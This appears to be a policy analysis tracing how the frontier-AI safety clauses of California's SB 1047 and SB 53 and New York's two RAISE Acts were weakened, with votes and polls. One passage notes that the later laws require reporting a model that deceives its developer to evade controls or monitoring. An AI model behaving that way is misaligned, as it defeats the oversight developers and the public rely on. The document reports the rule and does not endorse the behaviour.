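SB 1047 as introduced set the strictest conditions. A developer had to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. A parallel clause covered commercial, public or widespread use. The version that passed in August 2024 dropped the training clause. It forbade a developer to release a model, or to use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The original RAISE Act had a shorter provision that barred large developers from deploying a frontier model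 if that would create such a risk.

All of these clauses are conditional prohibitions. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that June, answered the bill's critics by saying that it "does not ban" AI above a compute threshold and would prohibit use only in extreme cases. The committee's analysts clearly favored the bill, but the statutory wording supports their description.

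None of the bill texts defines an unreasonable risk. If a developer estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model would help someone kill hundreds of people, it could not have determined from either SB 1047 or the RAISE Act whether it could go ahead. SB 1047 as passed lists four factors for a court to consider when judging whether a developer took reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's safety framework and how it compares with those of its rivals, but the factors don't set an acceptable level of risk.

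SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act contain no prohibition that depends on how dangerous a model is. The rewritten act forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The company must also pay its share of the state's costs.

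None of these bills proposed a ban for opponents to defeat. The changes to explain are the loss of the conditional prohibition and of the clauses on audits, shutdown and liability.

### The five texts compared

| | SB 1047 as introduced (February 2024) | SB 1047 as passed (August 2024) | Original RAISE Act (passed June 2025) | SB 53 as signed (September 2025) | Rewritten RAISE Act (signed March 2026) |
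|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute; some smaller models trained from a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Same as SB 53 |
| Covered developers | Anyone who creates, owns or is responsible for a covered model | Anyone who trains one, or spends over $10 million on fine-tuning one above a compute threshold | Companies that have spent over $100 million in total on frontier training compute | All frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
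| Definition of harm | Weapon causing mass casualties; $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or autonomous crimes; comparable threats | The same, but mass casualties also count for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons or autonomous crimes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 |
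| Conditional prohibition | On training and on release | On release and most uses | On release and most uses | None | None |
| Shutdown ability | Required, unless the developer can show the model is safe | Required | None | None | None |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Incident reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
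| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees, contractors, advisers and officers | None | Employees who work on safety risks | None |
| New state body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | None | No regulator | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages for those harmed | Attorney general can seek damages, including punitive damages | Penalties and court orders, no damages | Penalties only | Penalties only |
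| Maximum penalty | 10% of the development cost excluding labor, then 30% | 10% of the training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The rewritten RAISE Act differs more from the early bills than the row on incident reports suggests, because the definition of an incident also changed. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run a copy of the model. Under SB 1047 as passed and the original RAISE Act, the theft of a model's weights was reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act, a theft is reportable only once it has led to death or bodily injury. If a criminal gang stole a dangerous model's weights, the developer might therefore not have to report the theft until someone was injured or killed.

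Under the later laws, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to evade its controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The penalties also fell further than the table suggests, because SB 1047 tied them to the cost of a model's training compute. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 as passed allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million. The original RAISE Act allowed $10 million, and both of the later laws allow $1 million. The original RAISE Act's figures of $10 million and $30 million match SB 1047's percentages applied to a training compute cost of $100 million, the main cost threshold in both bills.

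### SB 1047 from February to June 2024

The original SB 1047 required developers to assess a model before training it. A developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it could enable one of the harms listed in the bill in a way that would be significantly more difficult without the model. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and account for capabilities that outside experts might draw out of the model by training it further.

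A developer that made this determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A new model could also qualify if it would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than a model that had already qualified.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and follow both official guidance and industry best practices. It also had to write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol", and send it to the state. After training, it tested the model and could try again to make the determination. The prohibitions applied only if an unreasonable risk remained despite these precautions.

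The weakness of this design was that the prohibition on training would have depended on the least reliable evidence, since a developer can only estimate what a model will be able to do before training it. Legislators softened this part of the bill first. The April 8 text from the California Legislature excused a developer that wrongly judged a model safe in good faith, as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. That version kept both prohibitions. In the April 16 text, the positive safety determination became a "limited duty exemption".

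In June, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing the exemption, which would put every covered developer under the full set of duties. The committee's detailed summary of the amended bill lists a prohibition on release but none on training, so it seems the prohibition on training was dropped between April 8 and June 18, well before the better-known August amendments.

Legislators also strengthened the bill in some respects. As introduced, it called for audits "including through third parties as appropriate", which let developers decide whether to use an outside auditor. The committee's version would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a model. The version that passed would have required annual audits from 2026, but developers would no longer have needed the certificate before release.

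The bill's coverage narrowed over the same months. By June, it applied only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, and the clause on models with similar performance had been removed. A model had to meet both the compute and the cost tests, so a developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train one for $60 million would have been exempt. This would have exempted more developers as computing became cheaper. A state agency could revise the compute threshold from 2027, but apart from adjustments for inflation, only the legislature could change the cost figure.

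### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener amended the bill again on August 15. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes by subject. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and tended to describe concessions as clarifications. But on the main points, his overview matches the text that passed two weeks later.

The amendments removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In the original bill, the division would have issued safety standards, accredited auditors, advised the attorney general on violations and charged developers fees to fund itself. It would also have drafted sample jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom a model had injured. The amendments gave three of its tasks to California's existing Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and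 making rules for auditors. A new Board of Frontier Models, which the amendments enlarged from five members to nine, would have approved the agency's rules.

The revised bill also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury. Instead of certifying their compliance under oath, developers would submit a signed "statement of compliance" to the attorney general. According to Calvin, this left the bill with no new criminal liability.

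The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is harder to assess. The earlier wording required a developer's safety framework to provide reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk, while the new wording required the developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model. Suppose a company tests a model for six months with the best available methods and misses a serious flaw. Under the assurance standard, a court would focus on whether the company had good grounds for confidence in the result, rather than on whether it behaved as a sensible developer would, which is the focus of the care standard. The new standard is probably more lenient about unexpected flaws. It is also more predictable, since it is the usual standard in American injury law and judges have long experience with it.

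This change did not weaken the conditional prohibition, which did not mention care. A developer that had done everything a reasonable company would do still could not release its model if an unreasonable risk remained.

The new limits on penalties were probably a larger concession. The original bill allowed a fine for any violation. After August, the attorney general could seek a fine from a developer for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that never wrote a safety framework might have paid no fine until something went wrong. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* observed that the amendments focused liability on events after they had happened. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply, which would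 have allowed some enforcement before then.

The original bill had also allowed a court to order a developer to shut down a model or delete it, including its weights. The August text omits both remedies but allows "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", which a judge might have read broadly in an emergency.

One of the August changes to SB 1047 anticipated SB 53. Until then, the bill required developers to send their full safety frameworks and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. With the division gone, Wiener required developers to publish both documents, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and to show the attorney general the full versions on request. Publication thus entered SB 1047 partly as a substitute for a regulator. SB 1047 also included a conditional prohibition and an annual audit, but SB 53 had neither and relied mainly on publication.

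### What SB 53 left out

SB 1047 still contained its conditional prohibition, shutdown duty, annual audits and damages when it reached Newsom, who vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law without any of the four. It also left out SB 1047's rules for owners of large computing clusters. Those rules would have required owners to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using.

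The liability provisions were deliberately dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 as passed let the attorney general recover damages and voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. When Senator Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 in mid-2025, one of his messages ended with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

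The audit requirement lasted longer. The Assembly's privacy committee added a clause to SB 53 that would have required outside audits starting in 2030, a delay of about four years meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law omits the clause, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a law firm's summary, lists third-party audits among the requirements dropped from earlier proposals.

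Wiener removed the audit clause late, in amendments made on the Assembly floor on September 5, 2025. The changes were large enough to send the bill back to the privacy committee. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the September 11 hearing, records Wiener listing the main amendments. He did not list the removal of the audits, and no member of the committee, which had added them, asked about it. A witness for Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties.

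Wiener did mention several other changes. The attorney general would lose the power to issue regulations, and the Department of Technology would instead recommend changes for the legislature to make each year. Developers would send their assessments of the risks from internal use confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing them. The heavier duties would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reprints a letter from supporters that still describes the earlier draft, under which the attorney general would receive incident reports and decide by regulation which developers the law covered.

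The same amendments extended some duties to smaller companies. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish a short report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. However, the clause on civil penalties applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general cannot seek a fine under SB 53 from a smaller company that ignores these duties.

SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and comply with a safety framework as well as publish it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they break it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and responds to incidents, among other things. But the law does not specify what the company's answers must be, so California can enforce only what the developer promises. For example,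 it can enforce a promise never to release a model that can help make a biological weapon, but only if the developer made that promise instead of a weaker one, such as to consider the risk.

A developer can also change the promises in its framework, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. SB 53 does not require the developer to publish the change before releasing its next model, although the developer must publish a report on that model no later than its release.

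Whistleblower protection carried over from SB 1047 to SB 53, but SB 53 protects fewer people. SB 1047 as passed covered employees generally, as well as contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

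SB 53 strongly protects the workers it covers. A worker who sues over retaliation need only show that reporting the danger contributed to the employer's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

### New York's two RAISE Acts

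The original RAISE Act adopted SB 1047's central prohibition but left out its audits, shutdown duty, whistleblower protection and new regulator. In one respect it was tougher than SB 1047 as passed, because the attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation without waiting for harm or an imminent threat.

The original act also covered some models that the California laws might miss. Knowledge distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities at much lower cost. The act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. SB 53 has no such rule, so it covers a distilled model only if that model's own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

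The act protected developers from some responsibility for other people's crimes. If a criminal used a model to cause a disaster, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the crime was a reasonably foreseeable result, and better design, security or safety measures could have prevented or reduced it.

S. 8828 replaced nearly all of this with language from SB 53. It adopted SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk, along with the ten subjects a safety framework must cover. It also removed the conditional prohibition and the rule on distillation, and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original amounts.

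The original act's text set its effective date as the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it, which was March 19, 2026. She signed the replacement eight days later. On a literal reading, the conditional prohibition was therefore in force in New York for about a week. No other frontier bill compared here had a conditional prohibition that took effect.

The New York legislature did obtain some provisions that California's law lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will receive the reports. The office can write rules, including ones that require more reporting or publication, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law. Developers must describe their practices "in detail", a phrase missing from the corresponding clause of SB 53. They also need the office's agreement to report on internal risks less often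 than every three months, while in California they can set any reasonable schedule themselves.

These additions could matter more than they seem to now. With its own budget and the power to make rules, the office resembles the Frontier Model Division that Wiener gave up in August 2024. But the office's powers concern information, and the act does not let it stop a release because a model is dangerous.

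### When each strong clause disappeared

| Clause | Where it last appeared | How it was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on risky training | SB 1047, spring 2024 | Amendment, apparently by June 18, 2024 |
| Frontier Model Division, perjury, "reasonable assurance", fines without harm, explicit deletion and shutdown orders | SB 1047 before August 15, 2024 | The August amendments |
| Conditional prohibition on release in California | SB 1047 as passed | Newsom's veto, September 2024 |
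| Shutdown duty, annual audits and damages | SB 1047 as passed | Newsom's veto, September 2024 |
| Outside audits from 2030 | A mid-2025 draft of SB 53 | Amendment before final passage in September 2025 |
| Conditional prohibition on release in New York | Original RAISE Act | S. 8828, signed March 27, 2026 |

In both states, the conditional prohibition passed both houses and disappeared only after the bill had reached the governor. This sequence suggests that the governors were responsible for its removal, whatever their reasons. It also counts against the idea that legislators found the prohibition too vague or the danger too remote to act on, since they had months to remove it from SB 1047 and removed other provisions instead.

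This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. A legislator who expects a veto or a chapter amendment can vote for a strong clause with little risk, because it will probably never take effect. Legislators were also willing to remove safeguards themselves, as the history of the audit clause shows. By the time SB 53 reached the Assembly floor, its author had lost one bill to a veto and was negotiating with the administration that had vetoed it.

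### One dangerous model under five texts

Suppose a developer with $800 million in annual revenue has spent $200 million on computing power to train a model above the compute threshold. Before release, its testers find that the model gives serious help with making a biological weapon, well beyond what public sources offer. None of the five texts treats this discovery as a reportable incident in itself, because no one has stolen, misused or lost control of the model.

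Under SB 1047 as introduced, the developer could not make a positive safety determination. It would have to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and could release the model only if no unreasonable risk remained of someone using it to cause mass casualties. Publishing the weights would be especially hard to justify, because the bill also counted capabilities that experts could bring out by modifying the model. The developer would have to describe the hazard in an annual certification to the Frontier Model Division, signed by a senior officer under penalty of perjury. A first violation could bring a penalty of 10% of its development costs excluding labor, or at least $20 million.

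SB 1047 as passed leads to much the same decision about release. The developer would have to assess the danger, keep detailed records of the tests, add safeguards, and withhold the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable. The prohibition would also cover the developer's ordinary internal use of the model. If the safeguards were good enough for a release, the developer would have to send the attorney general a statement assessing the possible harms within 30 days afterward. An outside auditor would check its compliance every year. If the developer released the model unlawfully, the attorney general could seek a court order at once, but a fine of up to $20 million would require actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A public release of this model might well qualify as such a threat. If an attack followed, the state could also seek damages.

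The original RAISE Act would likewise forbid both release and ordinary internal use while the risk was unreasonable. The developer would have to publish its safety framework and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. But it would not have to report the alarming result to the state, and no auditor would check for it, so New York might learn of the danger only after the model was in use. The attorney general could then seek up to $10 million for the unlawful release, even if no one had been hurt.

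Under SB 53, the company's own safety framework, not the state, determines whether the model is too dangerous to release. The company must follow that framework because its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. If the framework rules out releasing such a model, a release would break the law and carry a penalty of up to $1 million, which is less than half a day's revenue for this company. If the framework allows release with certain safeguards, the company may release the model once they are in place. By the time of release, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, with redactions where public safety requires them. It may not mislead the public about the danger. If it keeps the model for internal use, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

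The rewritten RAISE Act would produce nearly the same outcome from January 2027. The company would also have to keep a current disclosure statement on file and pay its share of the new office's costs. Breaking its own framework could cost it $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The office might use its rulemaking power to demand more information about the model, but it could not forbid the release on safety grounds.

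The result changes again if the company's revenue is $400 million, which is plausible for a young developer funded by investors. Under SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act, it would no longer be a large frontier developer. It would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not a safety framework or the biological weapon finding. SB 1047 as passed and the original RAISE Act based their coverage on computing costs, so either would still have forbidden the company to release the model while the risk was unreasonable.

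## Votes and opinion polls

In both California and New York, large majorities of legislators voted for frontier bills that still contained a conditional prohibition, and most polls found that voters favored SB 1047. Reluctance among legislators or hostility from the public is therefore unlikely to explain the retreat to transparency duties. But many AI bills pass by wide margins, so the votes on the frontier bills are weak evidence of support unless compared with votes on other AI bills.

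### How deepfake laws spread

Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for election deepfake laws, lists when each state bill on the subject passed or failed, up to June 15, 2026. The table below counts each state once, in the year of its first law.

| Year | States passing their first election deepfake law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 (California, Texas) | 2 |
| 2020–2022 | None | 2 |
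| 2023 | 3 (Michigan, Minnesota, Washington) | 5 |
| 2024 | 15 | 20 |
| 2025 | 7 | 27 |
| 2026, to mid-June | 5 (Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee, Vermont) | 32 |

The table leaves out Massachusetts, whose November 2024 law expired after three months. A court has struck down Hawaii's law, so 31 of the 32 states still had one in June 2026. This fits Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, which counts Maryland as the thirtieth state in May, since Louisiana followed in June.

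Nearly half of these states acted in 2024, the first presidential election year after ChatGPT's release. Both parties took part. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts deepfake laws of every kind, grouped by which party controlled the state. In a trifecta, one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers.

| Control of the state | Deepfake laws, 2019 to July 10, 2025 | Of these, passed in 2025 |
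|---|---|---|
| Republican trifecta | 80 | 37 |
| Democratic trifecta | 69 | 15 |
| Divided government | 25 | 12 |
| Total | 174 | 64 |

These totals mostly reflect sexual deepfakes, which were the subject of 42 of the 64 laws passed in 2025. Only eight dealt with political communications. Still, Public Citizen reports that election deepfake bills had support from both parties in every state that passed one.

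Deepfake bills with sponsors from both parties were the most likely to become law. In the 2025 sessions, legislators considered 141 deepfake bills with only Democratic sponsors, 88 with only Republican sponsors and 106 with both. By July 10, about 11% of the Democratic bills, 16% of the Republican bills and 28% of the bipartisan bills had become law. Some legislatures were still in session, so the final rates were probably higher.

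By contrast, the three states with frontier laws are all Democratic trifectas, and LegiScan lists only Democratic sponsors for SB 53. In the voting records, the two groups of laws differ more clearly in where they passed than in the size of their majorities.

### Deepfake bills that failed

Public Citizen lists about 190 election deepfake bills, and only 42 of them became law. Some of the others were duplicates, or legislators merged them into a bill that passed, and a few were still pending in June 2026, but well over half died.

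Some deepfake measures came close to becoming law. Alaska's legislature passed an elections bill, SB 64, only after removing its deepfake provision. Georgia's SB 9 passed both chambers in March 2025 but failed the following January. Maryland legislators failed to enact a bill in 2024 and again in 2025, when one passed both chambers, but succeeded in 2026. Governors vetoed two bills in Louisiana in 2024 and two in Virginia in 2025.

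Twelve states passed their first election deepfake law in 2025 or the first half of 2026, and in eight of them an earlier bill had failed or been vetoed. California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53 was therefore fairly ordinary in this respect, although the deepfake bills that passed did not generally have to give up their main rule. Louisiana enacted a law with prison terms after two vetoes.

Vetoes of deepfake bills are rare. Ballotpedia counts seven between 2019 and July 2025, or one veto for every 25 deepfake laws enacted. Governors have received five frontier-model bills, counting New York's chapter amendment, and vetoed one. Five bills are too few to give a reliable veto rate, but no deepfake bill faced a fight over the governor's signature comparable to that over the frontier-model bills.

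A state can evidently pass a frontier-model law without first passing an election deepfake law. Illinois has the country's toughest biometric law, and Governor Pritzker signed its frontier bill in July 2026. But by mid-June 2026, its legislators had passed none of the at least seven election deepfake bills they had introduced since 2023. Several of those proposals were then part of a larger elections bill.

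### Time from introduction to signature

Tennessee and South Dakota each took about two months to pass their election deepfake laws. Louisiana, Maryland and Rhode Island took about four, and Vermont took fourteen. SB 53 took 265 days (about nine months), longer than all of these laws except Vermont's.

Most of this difference comes from the legislative calendar. South Dakota's legislature finishes nearly all its work by March, so a bill there passes quickly or not at all. California's legislature votes on many bills at the end of August or in September, and the governor then has weeks to sign or veto them. Newsom signed the three election deepfake bills of 2024 in mid-September, less than two weeks before he vetoed SB 1047.

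New York's delay is more informative. The legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, and Hochul signed it 190 days later, after bargaining over its replacement. The replacement, S. 8828, took only 78 days from first committee to signature because legislators had already agreed to the deal. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), it went to its first committee on January 8, 2026, passed the Senate on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, and was signed on March 27.

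### Biometric laws spread more slowly than frontier laws

The use restrictions as a group did not pass easily. Illinois, Texas and Washington took nine years, from 2008 to 2017, to enact three dedicated biometric laws, while California, New York and Illinois enacted three frontier laws in a little over nine months.

How easily a bill passes may depend more on what it could cost a company than on whether it regulates a use or a model. A campaign can obey a deepfake labeling law for almost nothing, while a biometric law with private lawsuits can cost an employer millions of dollars. The private right of action seems to be the main obstacle for biometric bills, since many states accepted consent rules but none copied the Illinois system of private lawsuits with fixed damages. The frontier-model bills fit this pattern, because none of the versions that passed gave injured people a new right to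 sue.

### Floor votes on the frontier bills

The California votes were as follows:

| Bill | Chamber and date | Vote | Main content at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Senate, May 21, 2024 | 32–1 | Conditional prohibition and a new regulator |
| SB 1047 | Assembly, August 28, 2024 | 48–16 | Conditional prohibition, audits and damages |
| SB 1047 | Senate, August 29, 2024 | 30–9 | Same as the Assembly's version |
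| SB 53 | Senate, May 28, 2025 | 37–0 | Whistleblower protection and public computing |
| SB 53 | Assembly, September 12, 2025 | 59–7 | Transparency duties |
| SB 53 | Senate, September 13, 2025 | 29–8 | Same as the Assembly's version |

Several publications, including Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, give the Assembly vote on SB 53 as 45–7, which appears to be an early tally. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) also lists 45–7 but notes that the roll call was not yet available, and the official history records 59–7. An early count was also reported for SB 1047 a year before. The American Prospect gave an initial Assembly vote of 41–9, with at least two Republicans in favor, and said the full tally would come that night. The final vote was 48–16.

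The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, when the bill covered whistleblower protections and planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The bill's title was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" on July 2, according to GovBuddy. The duty to publish safety frameworks came after the May vote, and the Senate's only floor vote on the full bill was 29–8 in September.

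SB 1047 and SB 53 are therefore best compared on the final text of each. In the Assembly, the narrower SB 53 received 11 more votes in favor and 9 fewer against. In the Senate, where most members had been willing to vote for the stricter SB 1047, the vote went from 30–9 to 29–8. An election had changed some of the members in between, but dropping the conditional prohibition, the audits and the damages appears to have won over hardly any senators.

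Opposition to SB 1047 grew even as Wiener weakened it. One senator voted against the May version, which included a new regulator and penalties for perjury, and nine voted against the August version. Some may have been responding to the controversy, since the bill had become much better known over the summer and companies and members of Congress had come out against it. Others may have read it more closely the second time.

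SB 1047 passed the legislature but was vetoed. An override needs 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had passed with enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, so an override would have required support from members who had opposed it or not voted. SB 53 passed both houses with more than enough votes for an override, but it was not vetoed.

The New York Senate passed the original RAISE Act on a "near-unanimous vote", according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. City & State (2025) reports that the bill passed despite intense last-minute lobbying by technology companies. Legislators in both states thus accepted a conditional prohibition despite organized opposition.

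Near-unanimity is common in Albany, however. On June 12, 2025, the day it passed the RAISE Act, the Senate also approved a study of children who act as caregivers, 59–0, and a bill on lead water pipes, 53–6, according to the New York State Senate (2025). A more divisive bill, to repeal an old section of public health law on venereal disease, passed 38–21. Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) counts 856 bills that passed both houses that year. Few of them probably faced serious opposition on the floor, because leaders rarely bring up a bill that might lose.

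The Stop Deepfakes Act, from RAISE Act sponsors Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, is a closer comparison. It requires AI content to carry data about its origin. In 2026 it passed the Senate 60–1 and the Assembly 141–0, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). Judging by the Senate vote alone, the RAISE Act was about as easy to pass.

### Bills that never reached a vote

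Floor votes tend to overstate how willing legislators are to regulate, because they omit bills that die before reaching a vote. City & State reports that the New York AI Act, a broader bill on transparency, ethics and discrimination in AI, passed the state Senate in 2025 and then died in the Assembly. No assemblymember had to go on record against it, so the voting record shows only its success in the Senate.

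In California, the appropriations committee of each house places costly bills on a "suspense file" and later decides which of them may go forward. A bill that stays on the file dies without a floor vote, and the committee need not explain why. SB 53 went onto the file in both houses and came out of each with amendments. A few committee members could therefore have killed the bill before the 59–7 vote, so its author had good reason to satisfy them first.

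This also limits the comparison with deepfakes. Public Citizen's list includes bills that failed without any vote, which is why the success rate for deepfake laws looks so low. The frontier votes cover only bills that reached a floor vote, and a full list including those that never left committee would show more failures. The floor votes do show that legislative majorities in two large states supported a conditional prohibition, at least when legislators knew that a governor would make the final decision.

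### Seven polls on SB 1047

At least seven polls in 2024 asked about SB 1047. Support ranged from 28% to 78%.

| Dates in 2024 | Pollster and client | Respondents | Arguments in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | David Binder Research, for a sponsor of the bill | 800 likely California voters | None against | 77% support |
| July 9 | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% support, 20% oppose |
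| August 4–5 | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 California voters | Both sides | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| August 9–12 | Bold Decision, for the California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | Only against | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| August | AI Policy Institute | California voters | Both sides | 70% support |
| September 11–13 | YouGov, for a sponsor of the bill | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | None against | 78% support |
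| September 13–14 | AI Policy Institute, with a critic of AI regulation | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a think tank that wants tighter regulation of AI and uses polls to persuade politicians that voters agree. Its second poll and the Chamber's were less than a week apart and covered the same state, yet support differed by 37 percentage points. The margins of error were about five and three points, so chance cannot explain the gap, but differences between the questions can.

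David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if the systems could cause a catastrophe. Companies that failed to do so could be held accountable by the attorney general. This fairly summarizes the core of SB 1047, but few people oppose testing dangerous products, and the description mentioned no objections or cost.

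YouGov used nearly the same description four months later for the poll in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The 80% in the title is the share who wanted Newsom to sign the bill, and 78% supported it. Californians in May and Americans in September thus gave almost the same answer, even though most people outside California must have known little about the bill. The appeal of the description probably explains much of the support in both polls.

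The Chamber's poll was slanted much more strongly, and against the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the full questions. Before the one on SB 1047, respondents read that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to California within five years, an extraordinary figure for a state with roughly 18 million jobs. They then read that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave. The text included no arguments from supporters and did not use the word "safety".

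Some of this had a basis in the bill. The Frontier Model Division was in the text until Wiener removed it three days after the interviews ended, and a 10% fine on a model with $100 million in training compute would have come to $10 million. But a company able to spend that much on one model is not a small startup. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came from language in the bill. Wiener called it a "push poll" question, meaning one written to change opinions instead of measuring them, and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

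AIPI's polls gave both sides' arguments, but AIPI favors regulation and had written the polls itself, so opponents dismissed the favorable results as biased, as The Guardian noted. AIPI then wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a skeptic of AI regulation. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% in favor and 25% against, close to AIPI's earlier results. Support was 53% among Republicans, 58% among independents and 68% among Democrats. This is the most trustworthy of the seven polls because each side had a chance to remove wording that favored the other.

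Support weakened as respondents to the joint poll heard more from the opponents. When they compared the two sides' arguments at greater length, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they were also told which prominent people and groups were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%, which reduced the supporters' initial 37-point lead to 15. In the David Binder poll, by contrast, support rose from 77% to 82% after people heard more about the bill's provisions. Voters liked what SB 1047 would do, but some changed their minds when they heard what might go wrong. A well-funded campaign against the bill could probably have reduced its support further.

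### How firm the opinions were

Many Californians had no settled view of SB 1047, and some who supported the bill as the pollster described it may not have decided that it should become law. In AIPI's July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59% of respondents supported the bill, but only 47% thought their legislators should vote for it, and 38% were unsure. Asked whether Newsom should sign it, 52% said yes, 14% said no and 34% did not know.

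Few respondents expected to vote against anyone over it either. Asked about a legislator who supported SB 1047, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. Poll respondents tend to overstate how much a single issue affects their vote, so the true effect was presumably smaller. AIPI acknowledges that AI matters less to voters than other political topics. A governor who vetoed the bill would have gone against public opinion but lost few votes.

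The early August poll gives the best evidence on whether the public wanted a weaker bill. Anthropic had proposed amendments, and AIPI's *Poll* asked about several of them. Most respondents rejected them:

- 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17% preferred to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe.
- 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 16% wanted to remove it.
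- 51% opposed letting companies redact their published safety protocols, and 25% were in favor.

Ten days later, Wiener's amendments went against the larger group on all three points. AIPI had an interest in these results, and few voters can have already had an opinion about the Frontier Model Division, since 34% were unsure in July about creating it. But the bias would have to be very large for the 17% to have actually been a majority, so public pressure is not a plausible reason for the changes.

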